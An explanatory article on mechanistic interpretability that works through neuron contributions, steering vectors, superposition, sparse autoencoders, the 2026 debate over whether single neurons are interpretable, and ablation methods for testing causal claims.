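# Finding the neurons behind a language model's behaviour and building steering vectors from them

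## How a neuron adds to a language model's output

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Mechanistic interpretability is research into how the network computes those probabilities. Some researchers in this field look for the neurons (small units inside the network) that a particular behaviour depends on, such as switching from English to French or choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. Others change the behaviour by steering, which means adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it runs, without changing its trained weights. The two lines of work are closely related because a neuron also adds a fixed vector to that state, in an amount that depends on the text.

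### From a token to a prediction

Most large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector in a learned table called the embedding matrix, and the computation at each position in the text starts from the vector of the token there. Each layer then computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to a running total at each position, called the residual stream (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

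Suppose the text so far is "The parents" and the model has to predict a verb. Each layer makes two additions to the stream at "parents". The first comes from attention, which consists of several heads. A head gives a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, passes the vectors at those positions through a matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the stream. No other part of the model moves information between positions. The second addition comes from the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer), which handles each position separately and contains the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the stream after layer $i$ as a running sum, which in slightly different symbols is

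$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + \text{attn}^{(i)} + \text{mlp}^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = \text{the embedding.}$$

Each attention or MLP step takes a normalised copy of the stream as its input. Recent models usually use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Normalising does not change the stream itself, so the same addition makes less difference to a long stream vector than to a short one.

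After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised stream with a token's vector is that token's raw score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The odds between two tokens therefore depend only on their logit difference, which is one logit minus the other. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and raising every logit equally leaves the odds unchanged. Arora and colleagues use the logit difference to measure grammatical agreement, comparing "are" with "is" after "The parents" or "The parent".

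### One neuron, in numbers

The MLP layers of most recent models have gates. The version known as SwiGLU comes from Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. A neuron in such a layer has three weight vectors. Two of them, the gate vector and the up vector, determine how active the neuron is. The third is the output vector, one column of the layer's down-projection matrix. With $x$ for the normalised stream,

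$$\text{activation} = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{contribution} = \text{activation} \times w_{\text{out}}.$$

The nonlinearity is SiLU, also called Swish, defined as $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. It is nearly equal to $z$ for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. In between, it falls to a minimum of about −0.28.

Suppose a model's residual stream has only three coordinates, instead of the thousands in a real model. At some position in the last layer, the stream is (4, 4, −4). Its root mean square is 4, so with all gains equal to 1, the normalised copy is (1, 1, −1). Suppose the neuron has gate vector (1, 0.5, −0.5), up vector (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and output vector (0.3, −0.1, 0.2). The gate value is then 2 and the up value is 1.5. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 1.76 × 1.5 = 2.64. The neuron therefore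 adds 2.64 × (0.3, −0.1, 0.2), or about (0.79, −0.26, 0.53), and the stream becomes about (4.79, 3.74, −3.47).

Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0, 1) for "is" and (0, 1, 0) for "are", and no other neuron contributes. Without the neuron, the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" is −1. With it, the difference is about −0.60, and the odds of "is" against "are" rise from 0.37 to 0.55, so the model still prefers "are" but less strongly.

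A gradient is the slope of an output with respect to some number inside the model. In this example, it is the change in logit difference per unit of activation, for a very small change in activation. At an activation of zero, the slope is 0.15. Multiplying this by the actual activation, 2.64, gives a predicted rise of 0.396, close to the true rise of 0.402. The slope times the change in activation is a simple attribution score, an estimate of how much one unit of the model, here the neuron, contributed to the output. The estimate is good only near the activation at which the slope was measured. If the activation were ten times larger, the same slope would predict a rise of 3.96, but the actual rise would be about 2.70, because the residual stream vector would be longer and the final normalisation would divide by a larger number.

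A gated neuron can also subtract its output vector. With a gate value of 2 and an up value of −1.5, the activation in the example is −2.64, and the contribution changes sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both the up vector and the output vector leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of an activation therefore has no meaning on its own, because the neuron's contribution is the product of its activation and its output vector.

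A researcher who lists only the texts with the highest positive activations can therefore miss what a neuron does. *GLUScope* (2026), by the same two authors, examines a neuron in the final layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the word "again". On 67.7 per cent of tokens the gate was positive and the up value negative, so the neuron pushed away from "again". The interpretable cases were among the 17 per cent of tokens where both values were negative, which made their product positive, so the neuron promoted "again". The strongest of these often occurred where "again" was the right next word or a plausible one, for instance after "once". By contrast, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose activations are negative whenever its gate is open, so it adds the negative of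 its output vector, which promotes the token "John".

Claims such as "points towards the word 'again'" come from multiplying the neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the vector were the whole stream, and looking at which tokens get the highest and lowest scores. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) takes these to be the tokens that the neuron most strongly promotes and suppresses. The calculation ignores everything that later layers do with the vector, so it is more reliable for late layers than for early ones. Avrahamy and colleagues chose middle-to-late layers of Llama for that reason.

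Much of what a neuron adds is related to what activated it. Gerstner and Schütze compared the up and output vectors of neurons in 12 models and found that in the early and middle layers the two vectors tend to point the same way, so the neuron strengthens a direction already in the residual stream. In the later layers they tend to point in opposite directions, so the neuron weakens that direction.

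The full output of an MLP layer is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons. The idea of taking that sum apart goes back to Geva and colleagues, who compared the layer to a lookup table in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020, published at a conference in 2021). Each neuron's input vector was a key that matched some pattern in the text, and its output vector was a value, which they took to represent the tokens likely to follow that pattern. The models of that time had no gates, so each neuron had only one key. Gated neurons have two input vectors, which makes the comparison looser, but the sum has the same form.

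### From neurons to steering vectors

A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to the residual stream while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. The steering strength is the number by which they multiply it first. If $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ the strength, the operation is

$$r \leftarrow r + \alpha v.$$

A neuron's contribution has exactly this form, with the output vector as $v$ and the activation as $\alpha$. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore interprets a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The model itself sets $\alpha$ at each token.

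Changing an activation by hand is therefore also a kind of steering. Raising the example neuron from 2.64 to 10 adds 7.36 times its output vector, or (2.21, −0.74, 1.47), to the stream. Setting it to zero, which is one form of ablation, subtracts 2.64 times the vector. Adding 5 to the activation at every position adds the same vector everywhere, which is ordinary steering with strength 5. If the activation is instead held at 5, the output vector is multiplied by 5 minus whatever the activation would have been, so the amount added varies from token to token. Both methods use the same direction, and all later layers receive the altered stream as input. The addition itself is exact, but its effect on the text is harder to predict because every later layer contains nonlinearities.

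A steering vector need not come from a neuron. Many methods start from contrast pairs, which are matched inputs where only one shows the target behaviour. For example, "The parents" and "The parent" make a contrast pair for grammatical number. The simplest direction to build from such inputs is a difference vector, the mean activation vector on inputs with the behaviour minus the mean on inputs without it. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) describes a less tidy case, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was asked to improve the mathematics of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition and used them to build a direction that isolates the small model's tendency to loop.

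These methods are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. Chris Olah of Anthropic, quoted in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026), gives a fuller version in which features present together correspond to the sum of their vectors, and a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector.

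### Why neurons have coordinates of their own

The MLP's activations and the residual stream are both lists of numbers, but we study single entries of the first and whole directions in the second because of the MLP's nonlinearity. Ferrando and colleagues begin with a network that has no nonlinearity and simply multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. One could rotate the intermediate vector in any way, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get identical outputs, so the vector's individual entries would mean nothing in particular.

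A nonlinearity that acts on each entry separately removes this freedom. For example, ReLU, a simpler relative of SiLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by a quarter turn first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotation changes what the network computes, so the original axes matter. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. In a gated MLP, they correspond to the entries of the vector just before the down-projection, which are the neurons' activations.

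No such nonlinearity acts on the residual stream itself. As a result, *ARO* (2026) explains, one can rotate the stream of a model with RMSNorm without changing the probabilities the model gives for any text. This requires matching rotations of the embeddings, every matrix that adds to the stream and every matrix that takes input from it. RMSNorm allows this because a rotation leaves the root mean square of a vector unchanged, but its learned gains scale each coordinate separately, so one must first fold them into the matrix that follows. Individual entries of the stream, and of a neuron's output vector, therefore have no fixed meaning. The meaning of an output vector lies in its angles to other vectors, such as those of the unembedding matrix.

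Trained models do not fully match the theory. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found that some coordinates of the stream carry a disproportionate share of the information. The paper ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each dimension.

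The choice of coordinates matters in practice. Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that would preserve its subject-verb agreement when all other units were held at their average values. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when the units were activations before the down-projection than when they were entries of the MLP's output after it. They suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference.

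However, a privileged axis need not correspond to one idea. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In the best-known case, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A common explanation has been superposition, the proposal that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread them over shared neurons.

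That explanation led researchers to build the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on a model's activations. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature values,

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

and then rebuilds $x$ as a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by its feature value. Training favours accurate rebuilding with few nonzero values. Since every feature has its own fixed vector, an SAE also supplies candidates for steering. Lee and colleagues recall the most famous, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024: when the researchers increased it, the model's text turned towards the bridge. The rebuilt vector never matches the original perfectly, and whether the detour is necessary at all is again in dispute, since Tigges, Kowal and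 colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and several other groups now argue that the neurons themselves are clear enough to study directly.

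## Whether a single neuron is a meaningful unit

Searching for the neurons behind a behaviour is worthwhile only if single neurons do things that a person can describe. Most of the renewed arguments that they do came in October and November 2026 from researchers at Goodfire (an interpretability company) and in Anthropic's fellows programme. Critics replied within weeks.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

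Researchers began to doubt that single neurons are meaningful units when they looked at the texts that activate them. In one small language model, for example, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Attempts to describe neurons in words also mostly failed. Cammarata, who started a 2023 project at OpenAI to automate such descriptions, recalls that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

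Shone and Dunlap list other reasons for the move away from neurons. A neuron's description changes with the dataset that researchers draw the texts from. The way a model represents a concept seems to change between layers, which makes it hard to relate a neuron in layer 5 to one in layer 20. Recalling a fact also seems to involve many neurons, so there may be no single neuron to find. There is similar evidence from image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image model, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

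Superposition would explain why a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore give each concept its own direction, with a little overlap between them, even when there are more concepts than neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can take either sign, and must represent three concepts. It can assign them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU in a later layer sets the negative values to zero, so only the first concept remains. If the first two concepts are both present, their activations add up to (0.5,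 0.87), and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the right two concepts remain, but at half strength. Researchers call this kind of error "interference". It stays small on average only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few occur at the same time.

Neither neuron in this example stands for one concept. The first has activations of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 on the three concepts, and the second has 0, 0.87 and −0.87, so anyone studying either neuron alone would call it polysemantic. The forum comment *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* argues that a network trained long enough on a complex problem with sparse features would be inefficient if it did not do something like this. The commenter is more surprised that neurons ever correspond to single features.

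However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as the observation and superposition as one possible explanation. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent two concepts as directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. A network could also represent a concept nonlinearly, so that no single direction corresponds to it.

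### What sparse autoencoders cost

An ideal SAE for the two-neuron layer would recover the three hidden directions as features, one per concept, and turn the activations (1, 0) into the list (1, 0, 0).

In practice, the features an SAE finds depend partly on how researchers set it up. They have to train a separate SAE for each place in the model they want to study and choose how many features it has. A larger SAE often splits one feature of a smaller SAE into several narrower ones. A feature for mathematics might become separate features for algebra and geometry, and nothing in the model determines which set is correct.

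Errors in rebuilding can also make a model much worse at predicting text. According to Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, replacing the residual stream at one layer with the output of a state-of-the-art SAE usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. This was hard to see in papers because they tended to report the rise in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a linear scale, even though a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Leo Gao basically agreed, but proposed also judging SAEs by how well one can explain when each feature activates. Neel Nanda replied that converting loss into compute is difficult and guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors.

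Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, reports that SAEs consistently fail to remove polysemanticity, even when they reconstruct the activations well. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, cite work in which SAEs produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They say the same of several other methods, including some causal analyses, so going back to neurons does not remove the problem, and a description of a neuron also needs a test that a meaningless description would fail.

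### The Goodfire studies

Cammarata presents the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* as a working hypothesis. It starts with InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence for superposition, where almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, these versions should have had the most neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

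For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which a neuron's positive and negative activations count as two separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

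The history of that neuron makes the connection convincing. Without such a history, a reader could probably find some link between almost any two of a neuron's topics, so the 90 per cent figure depends heavily on who decides what counts as related. It also depends on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations, as Cammarata acknowledges.

In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues test neurons more directly, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and one shared expert processes every token. At each layer and token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If the original loss were 2.00, it would become about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall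 by about 6 per cent.

Most activations therefore matter little at any one token. But the surviving neurons differ from token to token, so the test does not show that 92.2 per cent of the neurons are useless. It also does not show that the strong activations are easy to understand, since a neuron can be strongly active on ten unrelated topics. Bushnaq's objection to linear loss scales applies here too, because a loss that is small as a percentage can be larger when measured in terms of training.

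To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped the activations where the neuron has the same role into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more causal influence than the others. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. An advantage of this grouping is that it does not depend on whether texts look alike to a person, though the researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

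They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. A second model, the judge, used only the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, but random text makes the test easy, so a description can pass even if it is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on text about Colorado's ski resorts, and its description reads "text about Colorado". The judge would separate ski reports from random web pages almost perfectly, but it would wrongly predict that the neuron fires on passages about Denver's city council.

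A harder test of a description is to use it to simulate the neuron. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues replaced the missing activations with ones predicted token by token from the description, which undid 73 per cent of the damage that any such replacement could have undone. The result covers only the range where the neuron is highly active. In another test, texts written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This confirms that the descriptions name something that activates the neurons, but other, undescribed inputs might activate them too.

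The most detailed reply so far concerns the ablation result. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert counted, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8. When all its neurons are ranked together, it needs 12 per cent to stay within the same rise in loss.

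The team then applied the 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In every family of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
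| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Explaining everything the largest Gemma model does at one token would therefore mean accounting for 286,000 activations. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer, since Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that an expert's neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent to that expert. Sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors, made neurons look almost as selective. The team has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

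Another gap is the choice of texts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate what a model does in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on familiar documents are weak evidence. The post suggests trying them on gibberish, system prompts, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than we learn from reading the prompt.

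### Judging a neuron by its output

Shone and Dunlap question how researchers had looked for polysemanticity. A neuron may fire on many unrelated inputs and still make the same useful contribution each time. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of activating texts would make this neuron look incoherent, and an automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

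To read what neurons add, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Unlike direct multiplication by the unembedding matrix, the J-lens includes an estimate of what the later layers do. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, here the change in each coordinate of the final residual stream per unit of change in each coordinate at layer $\ell$. For each layer, the researchers average this table over a thousand prompts, over positions $t$ in them, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

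$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial r^{(\text{final})}_{t'}}{\partial r^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right], \qquad \text{score of a token} = u_{\text{token}} \cdot J_\ell\, w_{\text{out}},$$

where $u_{\text{token}}$ is the token's unembedding vector. The second formula applies the lens to a neuron's output vector and leaves out the final normalisation. The averaging matters because the slopes on a single prompt also reflect what the model happens to be doing there. The average estimates which words a vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

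Suppose the example neuron from the previous section, with output vector (0.3, −0.1, 0.2), is in an earlier layer. Direct multiplication gives "is" a score of 0.5 and "are" a score of −0.1. But if the later layers, on average, leave the first two coordinates unchanged and turn each unit in the third into −2 units, the vector becomes (0.3, −0.1, −0.4) by the end, and both words score −0.1. The neuron then has no average effect on the choice between the two words, although direct multiplication suggested that it favoured "is".

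In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that in late layers the results collapse towards the model's output. This matters less for the "John" neuron, which is in layer 28 of 32 and promotes an output token. The average can also be poor, because some positions contribute very noisy gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore group the activations at each layer, compute a Jacobian for each group, and learn weights that mostly discard the bad groups.

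Slopes also describe only small changes. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, which shows that a direction's meaning can change with its strength. Ordinary neurons may not behave this way, since this vector was trained specifically to do so.

With these tools, Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This estimate covers what a neuron contributes on a particular occasion, not how many kinds of input can activate it, so it does not show that 99 per cent of neurons have one meaning. Steering, however, depends on the neuron's output, and in their companion piece they report that chosen neurons steer about as well as trained methods.

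They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is slightly at odds with the J-lens, whose purpose is to correct for changes between layers. The two are compatible if the meaning is only approximately preserved, with modest changes in most layers and large ones in a few.

The older objection to treating a single neuron as a meaningful unit still partly holds for factual recall, because researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can follow how the model recalls it but should not expect to find one neuron that stores it.

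### Where superposition may remain

Finding readable neurons does not rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a typical well-trained transformer probably has something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, its 4,096 coordinates have to carry information between 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each.

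Linsefors also thinks that compressing in both places would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use up more than the compression saved. The post's one piece of direct evidence comes from VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into subcomponents. VPD found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the layers were computing many more things than they have neurons, we would expect more active subcomponents than neurons, provided that VPD finds them all.

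This position explains why SAEs on the residual stream and studies of single neurons could both be useful. However, it still rests on toy models and one decomposition method. It also applies only to networks near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity would not need superposition anywhere.

### Splitting neurons into smaller parts

Avrahamy and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that most neurons mix several concepts, but they do not replace the neurons with SAE features. Their method, ROTATE, breaks up a neuron's own weight vectors and needs no text to do so. It relies on kurtosis, which measures how far a distribution is dominated by extreme values. For the scores $z$ that a vector gives to all tokens in the vocabulary,

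$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \frac{\text{mean of } (z-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 1 per cent of tokens share one high score and all the others score zero, the kurtosis is about 98. Neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts turned out to have unusually high values: the median one ranked at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

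Given a neuron's weight vector $w$, ROTATE looks for a nearby vector $v$ with high kurtosis by minimising

$$-\lambda \log\big(1+\text{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v),$$

where $z$ now holds the scores for $v$, and $\lambda$ sets how much kurtosis matters compared with staying close to $w$. The result is a "vocabulary channel". The method then masks the tokens that stand out most in that channel and searches again, 50 times per weight vector in the experiments.

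A language model described each channel and wrote texts that did or did not fit the description. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated its neuron significantly more than the others. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71 per cent of channels passed, against 49 per cent for the better of two SAE baselines and 25 per cent for a random baseline. In layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the figures were 46, 34 and 17 per cent. The SAEs were at some disadvantage because they were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, and Avrahamy and colleagues adapted them to decompose neuron weights. The samples were also small, with 100 neurons from each of two layers per model. Still, the combined descriptions of a neuron's channels explained the whole neuron better than two existing methods did, winning two to three times as often in direct comparisons.

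Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron adds a single concept at a time can be consistent with the neuron having dozens of channels, because many channels may be variations on one theme, and the input and output sides differ. Separate channels of a gate vector can respond to separate kinds of text, but the channels of an output vector always enter the residual stream together and in fixed proportions, because the neuron can only multiply the whole vector by one number. Later layers may use one output channel in one context and another elsewhere. Setting the neuron's activation to zero removes all the output channels at once, including any unrelated to the behaviour under study.

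## What would show that a neuron causes a behaviour

Suppose a neuron is active whenever a model writes French. Calling it "the French neuron" could mean four different things:

- **Correlation:** the neuron's activation indicates whether the model is writing French.
- **Necessity:** without the neuron, the model stops writing French.
- **Sufficiency:** activating the neuron makes the model write French whatever the prompt.
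- **Specificity:** changing the neuron affects the choice of language and little else.

None of these implies the others. For example, a neuron the model needs for every language is necessary for French but not specific to it, and its activation need not correlate with French.

Observation can establish correlation, but causal claims require a researcher to change the activation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that papers often claim more than their evidence supports. An activation might predict a behaviour only because an earlier part of the model causes both. If changing the activation changes the behaviour, then the activation affects the behaviour on the tested prompts, but changes elsewhere in the model might work equally well.

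*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) shows that neurons that help predict a behaviour may not cause it. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to detect tool misuse. Steering the neurons with the largest weights in the probe worked no better than steering control neurons. Steering neurons chosen for their estimated contribution to the output did work. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, it cut the rate of calls to non-existent tools from 53.4 per cent to zero. Steering the same number of random neurons in the same layers raised the rate to 58 per cent, so the effect depended on which neurons the researchers chose.

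Testing specificity also requires measuring other behaviours. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) did this for emotion recognition in a model that handles images and text. Setting 256 selected neurons to zero lowered the share of fear cases that the model recognised by 12.9 percentage points, but lowered the average for the other three classes by only 0.5 points. Zeroing matched control neurons had almost no effect.

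### Ways to change an activation

In all the usual interventions, the researcher runs the model up to the chosen neuron, overwrites its activation, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with the original. The interventions differ in the new activation value.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement "Paris is in France", 1 on the false statement "Paris is in Spain", and 2 on average over many statements.

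**Zero ablation** changes the 3 to 0. This is simple, but zero may be an unusual value for the neuron, so later layers receive a stream unlike any that ordinary text produces. Removing a vector also tends to shorten the stream, and the final normalisation then amplifies everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that zero ablation of an attention head could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been promoting that token.

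**Mean ablation** changes the 3 to 2, the neuron's average activation. This keeps the neuron's average contribution and removes what is particular to this input. The result depends on which texts are averaged. If they all show the behaviour, the average still includes the signal that the researcher wants to remove. For a neuron that is usually 0 and occasionally 10, the average may also be a value that it almost never takes.

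**Swapping** replaces the neuron's activation of 3 with 1, its activation on the other statement. The new value is realistic, but the test measures only the effect of the difference between the two inputs, so a neuron that the model needs equally for both will seem irrelevant. Swapping in activations from unrelated text avoids this problem, but the results vary with the text, so researchers have to average over many swaps.

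**Scaling** multiplies a neuron's activation by a constant, for example halving it from 3 to 1.5. This preserves the pattern of activation across tokens, but it cannot switch on a neuron whose activation is zero. The effect on behaviour may not be proportional to the change in activation. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, most of the impairment appeared only when the activations were scaled nearly to zero.

**Fixing** sets the activation to the same value at every token. It can activate an inactive neuron, which makes it useful for testing whether the neuron is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but it erases the neuron's normal variation. The chosen value also matters. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) reports that the same neuron can seem to control a behaviour at one strength and only degrade the text at another.

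Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these interventions on one scale. For a neuron with activation $a$ on an input and $a'$ on its matched opposite, setting the activation to $v$ gives a "dose" of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 swaps their activations. In the Paris example, mean ablation has a dose of 0, but zero ablation has a dose of −2, so it pushes the model towards "false" harder than the false statement does. If the two activations were 2.1 and 1.9, the dose of zero ablation would be −20. Setting a neuron to zero on every prompt therefore applies a different dose to each one.

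### Scoring a set of neurons

Most behaviours depend on more than one neuron, so researchers need to score whole sets. Let $m(S)$ be the average logit difference when the neurons in the set $S$ work normally and the model holds all others at their average activations. Let $\bar S$ be all neurons outside the set, $M$ all neurons, and $\varnothing$ none. The two standard scores, as Arora and colleagues define them, are

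$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(S)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar S)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Faithfulness measures whether the set of neurons is enough to produce the behaviour, and its ideal value is 1. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains without the set, so its ideal value is 0, despite its name.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0.5 with all neurons ablated. If it is 3.65 when only the neurons in the set are kept, faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.9. If it is 1.2 when only those neurons are ablated, completeness is (1.2 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.2.

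The set of all neurons gets perfect scores, so the scores mean little without the size of the set. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons, Arora and colleagues came close to perfect on both scores with about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position. But both scores are averages over the tested sentences, and neither measures what else the 200 neurons do.

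### When either of two neurons is enough

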